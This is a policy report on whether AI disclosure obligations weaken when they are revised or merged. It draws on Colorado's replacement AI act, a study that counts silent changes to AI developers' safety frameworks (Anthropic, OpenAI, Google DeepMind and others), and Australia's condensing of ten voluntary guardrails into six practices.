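# Whether transparency obligations weaken as AI standards are revised and merged

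## What AI disclosure requirements are and how frameworks are consolidated

An AI disclosure requirement is a rule or published promise that obliges someone who builds or uses an AI system to give specified information about it to a specified recipient. The recipient may be the public, the people a system affects, business customers, auditors or a regulator. "Disclosure obligation" and "transparency obligation" mean the same thing. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have written many such obligations since the late 2010s and now often revise and merge them. These changes may reduce how much the recipients learn.

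### The parts of a disclosure obligation

From January 1, 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a company in Colorado that uses software to rank job applications to tell applicants beforehand. If the software's output contributes to a rejection, the company must also explain the software's role within thirty days. The same duties apply to decisions on education, housing, credit, insurance, health care and public benefits, with exceptions. The act replaces the assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which contained similar duties for "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in such decisions.

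A disclosure requirement has six parts: who must disclose, what they must disclose, to whom, when, in how much detail, and the penalty for not disclosing. The two Colorado acts differ on all six.

| Part | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who discloses | A business whose AI system makes the decision or is a "substantial factor" in it | A business whose software "materially influences" the decision |
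| What | Use of the system; reasons for a refusal; a standing website statement; any discrimination the business discovers | Use of the tool; its role in a refusal |
| To whom | The applicant, directly where possible; the public; the attorney general | The applicant, though a prominent public notice suffices before the decision |
| When | Before the decision; no stated deadline after a refusal | Before the decision; within 30 days after a refusal |
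| Detail after a refusal | Principal reasons, the system's contribution, type and sources of data | The decision and the tool's role; on request, the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data |
| Penalty | Action by the attorney general, with a defense for firms that find and fix violations and follow a recognized risk framework | Action by the attorney general, usually after 60 days to fix the violation (until 2030) |

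Some of the changes between the 2024 and 2026 acts are easy to miss. The 2024 act covered systems whose output assisted a decision and could alter it, while the 2026 act covers only output that actually affects the outcome. The 2026 act also removes legal services from the list of covered decisions. Under the 2024 act, a business that withheld a trade secret had to notify the applicant and give a basis for withholding it. The 2026 act still requires the notification but no longer requires the business to give a basis.

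People who are not applicants lose the most information under the 2026 act. It has no equivalent of the website statement, which would have listed the types of high-risk systems a business was using, how it managed the risk of discrimination and what data it collected. It also has no equivalent of the duty to report discovered discrimination to the attorney general within ninety days. An applicant can still learn about her own case, but a researcher who wants to know which employers use such tools will have to look for individual notices.

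Other changes go in the opposite direction. The thirty-day deadline is new, as are the version number and the requirement that developers keep records for at least three years. The 2024 act already required deployers (the businesses that use the tools) to keep their assessments of each system's risks, and related records, for at least three years; the new act instead requires them to keep records that show compliance. The definition of "consumer" now expressly includes employees and job applicants. The attorney general must report each January, beginning in 2028, on enforcement actions and on the grace periods offered to violators. But the subsection that contains both this reporting duty and the grace period expires on January 1, 2030, which allows time for two reports. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation.

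Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the new law as focused on transparency requirements, and another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), summarizes the deployer's duties as "transparency and notice". Both descriptions are fair, but a reader couldn't learn from either that the new law no longer requires the website statements.

### Five kinds of document

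Disclosure obligations appear in laws, technical standards, codes of practice, government guidance and company policies, and a change of wording matters more in some of these than in others.

Laws are binding, and they usually leave the fullest public record of revision. The Colorado General Assembly's page for the new act, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists the votes and six amendments dated between May 5 and May 8, 2026. The governor signed the bill on May 14, thirteen days after its introduction. But the legislature repealed and reenacted the whole part of the statute, so the bill prints all of that part as new text. The official summary sets out the new requirements but does not list any disclosure duties that were removed, so readers have to compare the new act with the old one to find them.

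Technical standards are specifications that committees agree on at bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Standards bodies number their editions, but many sell the texts and circulate working drafts mainly among participants, which makes changes harder for outsiders to trace.

Government guidance does not bind by itself either, but it can gain legal force when a law refers to it. The 2024 Colorado act made the "latest version" of a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, one of the standards for judging a deployer's risk management. NIST could therefore have changed what counted as reasonable conduct in Colorado by editing the framework, without a vote by the state's legislators. The 2026 act dropped the reference.

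A code of practice is a set of commitments, often drafted by officials or outside experts, that companies choose to sign. The EU's code for general-purpose AI models (models usable for many tasks) is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with binding law. The public can compare its successive drafts. Company policies are the least binding, because a company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes. The company also decides whether the old version stays online.

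Many AI transparency frameworks are voluntary. Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* compares eight frameworks as they stood in 2024 and classifies five as voluntary: the OECD's AI principles, the commitments companies made at the Seoul summit, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, NIST's framework and the UK government's white paper. Of the other three, the EU AI Act was binding, a Council of Europe convention was binding on the states that ratify it, and a US executive order was partly binding until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

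### Why frameworks overlap, and why people want to merge them

Consolidation means revising, merging or replacing several requirements or frameworks so that fewer remain. Its advocates usually say they want to stop companies from reporting the same thing twice, lower the cost of compliance, and make disclosures comparable.

New rules on automated decisions start in California and Colorado on January 1, 2027, and employers with applicants in both states may owe two notices, one or none for the same hiring process. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the rules. California's apply only to businesses above certain thresholds of revenue or data use, and only where software substantially replaces human judgment. Colorado's have no size threshold and cover tools that merely influence the outcome. So if a recruiter understands a tool's ranking, weighs it against other evidence and has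 authority to overrule it, the employer owes a notice in Colorado but not in California. Where California's rules do apply, the notice must contain far more than Colorado's, including the categories of personal information that affect the output, the human's role and the right to opt out.

International comparisons show the same pattern on a larger scale. Giardini, Fischer and Fritz (2024), in *Two AI Transparency Concerns that Governments Should Align On*, coded eleven AI rulebooks from seven jurisdictions, some of them still proposals. All eleven contained some demand for technical disclosure. Brazil's proposal covered every AI system but asked for limited detail. The EU covered only general-purpose models and high-risk systems, which are those in listed sensitive uses that must meet extra requirements, but it listed precisely what their makers must disclose, partly in a public database.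 Transparency accounted for about a quarter of the requirements in the Argentine, Brazilian, Canadian and South Korean texts, 15 percent in China and the EU, and under 10 percent in the United States. These shares measure emphasis rather than strength, since a vague principle and a detailed duty each count once.

Giardini and colleagues argue that divergence is costly, especially for small firms, and that it harms the people disclosure is supposed to help. Users rarely know which systems a rule covers, so someone used to seeing AI labeled in one setting may wrongly assume that an unlabeled system elsewhere is not AI.

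*Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, is the most detailed study of what the documents mean by transparency. It checks seven texts, including the EU AI Act, an ISO terminology standard and an engineering standard on ethics in system design, against criteria such as whether they cover training data or name auditors as an audience. At least two authors rated each text. No two texts had fully compatible conceptions of transparency. All seven addressed end users, but only four explicitly named testing or auditing organizations, and only two, the AI Act and a German specification, dealt specifically with regulators.

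Given that finding, the effect of a merger depends on which requirements the drafters keep. If they keep only what all the source texts share, auditors and regulators are no longer recipients. If they keep everything that any source contained, the merged text is more demanding than each of its predecessors, and companies that hoped for lighter requirements do not get them. Most real mergers will fall between these two outcomes. Howell and Ifayemi, in *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, favor alignment but warn against using it to settle on a "lowest common denominator". They also concede that in 2024 there was not yet much conflict to resolve, because most of the frameworks specified little about the form or content of the documents they required. They expected conflicts to emerge later, as regulators added detail.

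Companies have their own reasons for wanting rules to be aligned. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, urged Colorado's Department of Law to make its rules interoperable with existing compliance regimes. Crenshaw also asked for a narrower scope and a later start, but a government could grant interoperability without granting either. In the same rulemaking, the privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay pressed for stronger rules.

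### How an obligation weakens or strengthens

An obligation weakens when a change makes it less binding, narrower, later, less detailed or owed to fewer recipients. This can happen in at least seven ways, and Colorado has examples of most of them.

- Optional wording: "must" becomes "should" or "may". The 2026 act contains both strengths. A developer's records have to include version identifiers and change logs, whereas a deployer's "may include" them.
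- Merging: two duties become one, and the survivor may carry less. A Colorado lender can skip the state notice if its federal credit notice also meets the state's requirements, so the content survives. A hospital can satisfy its duty to most patients with a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, placed among its other paperwork on patient rights.
- Exemption: a group drops out of the duty. *SB25-318* (2025), a Colorado bill that failed, would have excused smaller employers from some requirements when they used AI only to recruit outside candidates, provided they met certain disclosure conditions.
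- Shorter form: the duty remains but calls for less, as when "principal reasons" for a refusal gave way to a description of the tool's role.
- Delay: Colorado's original start date was February 2026, and legislators moved it to June 30. After a federal lawsuit, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce the old act while its replacement was pending. Crenshaw has asked for twelve months more, counted from publication of the final rules.
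- Fewer recipients: the information still exists but goes to fewer people, or stays inside the company.
- Unannounced change: the author alters the text and leaves the alteration out of its own account of the revision. Researchers can detect this only by coding successive versions statement by statement.

Enforcers can also soften a duty without changing its text. Crenshaw quotes a cover letter in which the Colorado department promises to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. Crenshaw complains that such a statement does not bind the department later, but this means that applicants cannot rely on it either.

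Drafters can also make the opposite of each of these changes, which strengthens a requirement. They can turn "should" into "must", add a deadline, include a group they had left out, ask for more detail, name a new recipient, attach a penalty or restore a clause that an earlier draft had cut. Alongside its exemptions, the failed 2025 bill would have required a business that withheld information to supply specified information about doing so. A single revision often weakens some requirements and strengthens others, so counting only the losses would be misleading.

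### Three rival answers

There are three views on whether disclosure obligations weaken overall as AI standards are revised and combined. The first is that they do, because each revision removes or softens something, mostly information the public would have seen. The second is that revisions only tidy up the text. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) takes this view of Colorado's new act, describing it as a shift of focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. The third is that early texts set out more than anyone will carry out, and later ones replace them with fewer duties that actually bind. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both Colorado acts, leans toward this view. In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), he calls the 2024 law "pretty aggressive" and says he was perhaps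 a little ahead of his time.

The three answers imply different changes to the text. If revisions only tidy the text, every old duty should have a traceable place in the new version or an equivalent elsewhere. If obligations erode, more duties should be removed or weakened than added. If binding duties replace promises, there should be fewer duties, but those that remain should gain a start date, an enforcer and a penalty.

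Colorado doesn't fit any of these neatly. The new act has no equivalent of the website statement, which suggests that the revision did more than tidy the law. Comparing the two texts, the public has lost more than it has gained. But Zweifel-Keegan points out that the 2024 act was never implemented, so the first notices to applicants, in January 2027, will still be more than businesses had to provide before. Much of the disagreement about whether transparency is weakening comes from this choice of baseline.

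Environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting, in which companies publish information on matters such as emissions, working conditions and board oversight, has a longer history than AI disclosure and can be compared with it. ESG reporting began largely under voluntary standards, and standard-setters have since merged many of them. Some governments have made reporting compulsory and then reduced the requirements.

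## Tracing commitments from one version to the next: AI developers' safety frameworks

The comparison of Colorado's two acts covered only one pair of texts. Finding out whether disclosure obligations weaken more generally requires comparing many revisions under a fixed rule for what counts as a change. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) did this for AI developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have published one.

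In a typical framework, the company names dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, promises to test whether a model has crossed it, and states what will follow if it has. Most of these commitments are promises to act, and only some are disclosure obligations, such as a promise to share test results with a government. The company's own account of a revision is also a kind of disclosure, and outsiders who don't compare the full texts depend on it to learn whether any promise has changed.

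### How to count a change

Zhu collected 43 public versions of the twelve frameworks and every changelog, announcement or marked-up copy in which a developer explained a revision. Seven developers had issued more than one labeled version: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The study traces twelve of their nineteen revisions. Anthropic had published redlines, which mark every insertion and deletion, for five of the other seven revisions, so the study treats those five as fully disclosed.

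The unit of the count is the commitment: one statement in which a company binds itself to a practice. The wording can bind at four levels of strength:

1. "must", "will", "commit to", and plain present-tense statements of practice
2. "intend to", "aim to", "expect to"
3. "may", "could", "consider"
4. "recommend", "encourage"

Google DeepMind weakened its commitment to update safety cases between two versions of its framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) states that the safety case for a released model, meaning the company's argument that the risks are acceptably low, "will be updated". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), published later the same year, states that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".

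For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for the passage on the same subject in the newer one and recorded one of five outcomes: retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated. "Relocated" means that the commitment now appears only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. Zhu then searched the newer version for commitments with no predecessor and recorded these as "added". Zhu recorded a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another.

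A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who is responsible, how binding the wording is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. New section numbers and rewording at the same strength don't count. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" counts because such a list defines the scope, but dropping an item that follows "for example" doesn't.

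The last step is to set each material change against the company's own account of the revision. Would someone who read only that account learn that this commitment had changed in this direction? If so, the change is announced. If the account names the commitment, or the class it belongs to, without indicating how it changed, the change is partly announced. Otherwise it is silent. The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that such a reader would miss, and it comes in two forms, because partly announced changes can go on either side of the line:

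strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy from version 2.2 to version 3.0, in February 2026, made 86 material changes, more than any other revision in the study. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is 58 ÷ 86 = 0.67. The lenient rate, which counts only fully unannounced changes, is 27 ÷ 86 = 0.31.

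Anthropic announced the best-known change in version 3.0, the removal of its unilateral promise to pause, and explained it at length. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. A change to the timing of assessments was only partly announced. Under version 2.2, a model needed a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold gain in "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or after six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic announced that it would instead publish reports every three to six months, but nowhere stated that it had dropped the fourfold trigger. The unannounced changes included dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than the baseline. Anthropic also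 moved its plans for security audits into a separate compliance document, but its account of the revision does not link the plans to that document.

### What the count found

The table gives Zhu's figures for each revision. "Lost force" combines weakened, removed and relocated commitments.

| Revision | Form of account | Lost force | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
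| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemized | 47 | 10 | 22 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 56 | 4 | 26 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | Itemized | 30 | 2 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 17 | 7 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemized | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemized | 11 | 13 | 57 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | Itemized | 9 | 4 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
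| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 11 | 4 | 9 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| xAI, four revisions | None | 43 | 23 | 22 | – | – |

Eight revisions came with an account of what had changed. Of their 392 material changes, 252 (64 percent) were silent under the strict reading and 118 (30 percent) under the lenient one. The two counts differ by 134 changes for which the company named a general area but not the specific change. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so these figures exclude it. Counting all 88 of its material changes as silent would raise the overall figures to 71 and 43 percent.

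These rates also depend on how finely the text is divided. If a changelog entry covers a whole section in which five commitments changed, counting by commitment gives a higher rate than counting by section. Counted by section, the strict rate falls to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent. The commitment-level rates are more relevant to a reader who relies on one particular promise, while the section-level rates suit someone who only wants to know which parts of the document to reread.

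Length did little to help readers. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 left two-thirds of the changes unclear in about 14,000 words, while Google DeepMind's 358-word account of version 3.1 had the lowest strict rate in the group. Itemized accounts did somewhat better than narrative ones (61 percent against 70), but with only eight revisions this could easily be chance (p = 0.13). The strict rate tended to fall as the number of separate items rose (rank correlation −0.58), and the correlation with the number of words was weaker (−0.24). Microsoft's account was the obvious exception, with six brief items that left 86 percent of its changes unclear. Zhu also checked one of Anthropic's redlines, for the revision from 3.0 to 3.1, and found that it marked all five material changes, including two that a reader of the accompanying prose would have missed.

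Of the 306 older commitments that changed materially, 230 (75 percent) became weaker. (The rows of the study's table add up to 307.) Weakenings were also harder to spot, since under the strict reading 70 percent of them were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. Weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions.

That gap nearly vanishes under the lenient reading, where companies left 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings out of their accounts. But they described the weakenings they did include less clearly. For 37 percent of weakenings, they named the topic without saying whether the commitment got weaker or stronger, compared with 22 percent of strengthenings. Microsoft, for example, used to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve, and now promises to do so at least every twelve months. Its changelog describes this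 as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

### What the 75 percent leaves out

The 75 percent is the share of the older commitments that changed and lost force. Of all 537 commitments in the older versions, 230 (43 percent) lost force, another 230 (43 percent) stayed the same and 14 percent gained force.

It also leaves out the 173 additions. When they are included, weakenings make up about 48 percent of the 480 material changes, so gains slightly outnumber losses. Meta added 57 commitments in a single revision, and without Meta the share of weakenings rises to 55 percent. The count of additions for Naver is too high because the only public English text of its 2024 framework is a summary page, so some commitments that look new may not be.

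Counting only lost commitments would make any thorough rewrite look like a retreat, but a simple balance of gains and losses assumes that a new commitment can make up for a lost one, whatever the two are about. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is a good test of that assumption because it drops promises about what the company would do and adds promises about what it would reveal. It has a section on Risk Reports, with rules on publication, redaction and external review, and another on the Frontier Safety Roadmap. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, judges both valuable for transparency, though they still rest largely on self-reporting. It concludes that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company won't follow in practice, but raises the concern that other developers will use the revision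 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The argument against treating a risk report as an offset for the lost promise to pause is that the two serve different purposes. The report describes how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are, but it doesn't replace a promise made in advance about what Anthropic would do in response. A narrower test can apply to disclosure obligations, where an addition makes up for a removal if it gives the same recipient information that serves the same purpose. By this test, version 3.0 may well be a net gain for the public's knowledge of risks, even though it is a loss for anyone who relied on the promise to pause.

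### Promises to disclose

One of Zhu's nine categories of commitments covers disclosure, meaning what test methods and results a company will publish, to whom and when. It contains 47 material changes, 42 of them in revisions that came with an account. Of those 42, 29 (69 percent) were silent under the strict reading and 12 (29 percent) under the lenient one. The margin of error on the strict figure runs from 54 to 81 percent, so disclosure commitments look much like the rest. Changes in governance, such as which body approves a decision, were silent most often, at 78 percent, and changes in which risks a company will test for were silent least often, at 46 percent.

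The category table doesn't separate losses from gains, so the 47 changes include any new disclosure promises as well as weakened ones. The coding sheet is public, so a more detailed breakdown is possible.

A disclosure promise can also weaken without being reworded, if a definition it depends on changes elsewhere in the framework. Since version 2.0, Google DeepMind has stated that it will "aim to share" information with governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". This promise is on the second rung of the ladder, and its wording has hardly changed. But how much governments can expect to hear depends on where the company sets the critical capability levels.

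### Google DeepMind's lost number

One of these levels concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Its wording first appeared in Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and most recently in Version 3.1 (2026).

| Version | What the model must do | How much acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | "Could significantly accelerate" research at a leading lab | "e.g. improving the pace of algorithmic progress by 3X" |
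| 2.0, February 2025 | "Can or has been used" to accelerate AI development | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" |
| 3.0, September 2025 | "Has been used" to accelerate AI development | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Same as 3.0 | Same as 3.0 |

The move from three times to two probably strengthened the commitment, since a model would reach the level sooner, although the two versions measure slightly different things. Version 3.0 dropped the number, which Zhu treats as a standard case of a threshold losing its numerical anchor. Under the study's own rule, though, an example after "e.g." is only illustrative, so dropping the "2x" would not have been material by itself. Version 3.0 also made two clearly material changes. It removed the dated baseline, and it removed the word "can", so a model now reaches the level only once the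 acceleration has happened. An outsider with good data could once have argued that progress had doubled against 2020–2024 and that the company should act, but would now first have to argue about what "historical" and "substantially" mean.

Google DeepMind described its reasons differently. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest governance, and cited lessons from using earlier versions. "Sharpened" describes this clause poorly, but it better fits the neighboring level, for full automation of AI research. That level used to refer to "the AI R&D pipeline" and now refers to the work of any team at Google trying to improve AI capabilities, which is easier to check, at least from inside the company. Version 3.0 also added a level for harmful manipulation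 and extended safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that can accelerate AI research.

Version 3.1 strengthened ten commitments and weakened six. Google DeepMind introduced a lower tier of thresholds, to catch risks before they become severe, and recommended tighter security for models that people could misuse. It didn't restore the number. It also changed a statement that the framework "will be updated" at least once a year to "will be reviewed", and didn't list this in the changelog. The practical difference may be slight, because version 3.0 already described the yearly process as an assessment after which the company "may" make updates. Even so, Google DeepMind clearly announced eight of the ten strengthenings but none of the six weakenings that Zhu found in this revision.

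The revision from 1.0 to 2.0 is not among the twelve that Zhu traced, but it would have added examples of both stronger and weaker commitments. The company first promised to inform governments in version 2.0, having written in version 1.0 only that it was exploring policies on alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies". In version 1.0 it also aimed to run new tests with every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, but version 2.0 replaced these intervals with "regularly".

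Other companies have also dropped numbers from their frameworks, including Anthropic, which removed its fourfold trigger. xAI used to accept a model for release if it was dishonest less than half the time on the MASK benchmark. In June 2026, it replaced this threshold with a qualitative judgment of whether the risk is acceptable. Naver's 2024 framework aimed for quarterly assessments, or sooner if performance increased sixfold. Version 2.0 relies instead on assessments before and after launch, based on context, use and impact. Naver did announce this change.

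### OpenAI's promise of outside access

OpenAI's first framework, a beta version from December 2023, promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models at release, so that outsiders could test them in more depth. This is a disclosure obligation with named recipients, and the word "will" places it in the strongest category of commitment. In the second version, from April 2025, Zhu found only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. None of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog covers this change.

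The study first classed the promise as removed, then reclassified it as weakened after three repeat codings all treated the discretionary clause as its successor. Both classifications count as a loss of force, but the choice between them depends on which later passage a coder accepts as the promise's successor.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* emphasizes what the new version adds. It describes new Safeguards Reports on how the company designs protections and checks that they work, and it repeats the company's promise to publish its findings with each frontier model. Because the Safeguards Reports go to an internal advisory group, which makes recommendations to the company's leadership, they can't make up for the access outsiders have lost. The published findings may do so in part.

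OpenAI continued to give outsiders access. Its *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving testers early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards and, for some organizations, the model's written reasoning. The weaker wording may therefore have harmed outside researchers little so far. But OpenAI could now end this access without breaking a written promise, and researchers it refused would have no clause to cite.

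### Why Anthropic loosened its promises

Anthropic has given the fullest explanation for loosening its framework. It says version 3.0 is meant to keep what had worked, improve the rest and make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). It also says it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable in the current environment" (quoted in Zhu). Version 3.0 separates what the company promises to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

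In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone who worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch such policies recalls that one aim was to create "forcing functions". If a company had said publicly that a certain model would be unsafe to train without certain protections, it would have a reason to build them quickly. A promise only has this effect while the company expects to keep it. If competitors go ahead anyway and the protections aren't ready, the company has to break the promise, rewrite it or fall behind.

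This explanation supports the view that early texts contain more commitments than anyone will carry out. It accounts reasonably well for the pause, but not for the list of capabilities that disappeared without a mention, since keeping a list would have taken little effort whatever competitors did.

### How far to trust the figures

Zhu is the sole author, and no one else coded the texts independently. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, assisted with the first pass over all 710 entries. Zhu then decided 244 individually and accepted the rest after a spot check. Later consistency checks also used Claude models. Using Claude did not necessarily bias the results, but two of the eight revisions with an account are Anthropic's own, and they supply 165 of the 392 changes. Excluding Anthropic, the share of changed commitments that lost force falls from 75 to 67 percent.

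The coders agreed closely on whether a change was material and on its direction, but much less on whether the company had announced it. Two further models coded a sample of fifty entries, and their agreement with the final codes on this last question was about 0.6 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is below 0.667, the conventional minimum for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partly announced, so they affect the strict rate but not the lenient one.

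The lenient rate was also sensitive to how entries were coded. After 249 entries were disputed in repeat codings, Zhu re-examined them and moved many from silent to partly announced. The lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64. A cautious reading is that readers of a company's own account can't tell how most commitments changed, and that for between a third and a half of the changes they may get no hint.

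Nobody has calculated the same rate for other documents, such as bank disclosures or privacy policies, so it isn't clear whether 64 percent is unusual or typical when people summarize a long document. The rate also measures only what outsiders can see, and Zhu says explicitly that silence is not evidence of an intention to hide anything.

### Duties to explain a revision

Two sets of rules now require developers to explain changes to their frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and, if they make a "material modification", to publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to reassess their frameworks at least every twelve months and to add a changelog to each update explaining how and why the framework changed. Signatories must also send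 each update within five business days to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees such models.

Both duties are additions, since a company could previously rewrite its framework without telling anyone. But Zhu argues that they require the wrong thing. A justification explains why a framework changed without listing what changed, and a changelog can satisfy the European rule with the kind of general statement that already leaves a third of changes only partly announced. There is no sign so far that the duties have made revisions clearer. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions completed before 2026 and 67 percent for the five completed after, but the sample is far too small to measure a law's effect. Zhu found no published account of xAI's June 2026 revision, which made 44 material changes. Whether SB 53 required one depends partly on the meaning of "material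 modification", which the act doesn't define.

Legal duties can also lead a company to reduce a voluntary promise to the legal minimum. Microsoft's change from six months to twelve seems to be an example, because the company cited its regulatory obligations and twelve months is the interval in the EU code.

Zhu proposes an enumeration duty, which would require a developer to list every material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. This would take little work. For Anthropic's version 3.0, the list would have had 86 entries and been far shorter than the account Anthropic published. The AI Office could start checking developers' accounts of their changes at once, since it already receives the updates.

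The proposal has some gaps. The company would decide which changes are material, and Google DeepMind could reasonably have argued that "e.g. 2x" was only an example. Zhu suggests that a redline would satisfy the duty automatically, but in the one redlined revision the study traced, Anthropic published nothing that gave the direction of two of the five changes. A list of changes is also of little use without the old text. Anthropic's changelog for its separate compliance framework is close to what Zhu has in mind, but the company has withdrawn the framework's three earlier versions from the site that hosted them, so nobody can check the changelog against them.

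A list would not prevent weakening either. Meta's changelog states plainly that the measure for models above its high-risk threshold changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". A duty tied to new versions would also miss changes made without a new version number, as happened earlier at Meta. By late March 2025, the company had replaced the file for version 1.1 of its framework with another under the same version number. The new file no longer covered models that match the most capable existing ones, only those that exceed them.

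## Merging requirements: Australia's ten guardrails become six practices

Readers can usually match each promise in a company's old safety framework to one passage in the revised version. Merging makes this harder because one new clause may replace several old ones. In October 2025, the Australian government cut its voluntary AI standard from ten "guardrails" to six "practices", and from 116 numbered clauses to 74. It said it had integrated every old practice into the new text. It also published a crosswalk, a table showing where each old clause went, so anyone can check the claim.

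### How ten became six

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (September 2024) provided guidance for any organization that builds or uses AI. Its ten guardrails covered accountability, risk management, data, testing, human oversight, informing users, handling challenges, sharing information between suppliers and customers, keeping records, and consulting the people affected. The department focused on deployers, who make up most of the Australian businesses using AI, and promised fuller guidance for developers in the next version.

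The standard created no legal duties, but the department wrote that it "sets expectations for what future legislation may look like". In the same month, the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, which according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute focused on testing, transparency and accountability. The department aligned nine of its voluntary guardrails closely with the mandatory ones. The tenth mandatory guardrail was a conformity assessment, a formal check that a system meets the rules, and the department described voluntary record-keeping as preparation for it.

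On October 21, 2025, the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* replaced the standard. The centre, which is part of the same department, said it had condensed the guardrails, removed redundant language and extended the advice to developers. Most businesses it consulted had wanted simpler guidance that was easier to act on, especially for small firms. It also cited a survey in which 78 percent of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI, but only 29 percent had put the relevant practices in place. That gap is a serious reason to simplify, since a standard that few firms apply does little to inform the public, whatever its wording. But the figures don't show that the standard's length caused the gap.

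The guidance comes in two versions. *Implementation practices*, for specialists, contains the 74 clauses, and *Foundations*, for organizations new to AI, contains 30 short items. In 2026 the government put both on a new website, where the *Essential AI practices* page directs beginners to the short version and more advanced users to the long one. The PDFs there are still dated October 2025, although the web text differs slightly from the original.

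### What became of the mandatory guardrails

The government dropped the mandatory guardrails six weeks after it published the new guidance. The Productivity Commission, which advises it on economic policy, had recommended against them in August 2025. According to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*, the commission preferred existing technology-neutral laws because it feared that the guardrails would discourage innovation. On December 2, the government released a National AI Plan that relied on existing laws (Reuters, *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules*, 2025). Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called this "a major reversal". Dropping the guardrails also removed the main outside pressure to follow the voluntary text, because organizations no longer had a matching law to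 prepare for.

Policy changed direction again in July 2026. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, the government promised standards for large data centers and AI training, with legislation due in early 2027. Weatherall was not surprised, and said in Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* that "merely aspiration and voluntary standards aren't doing a lot."

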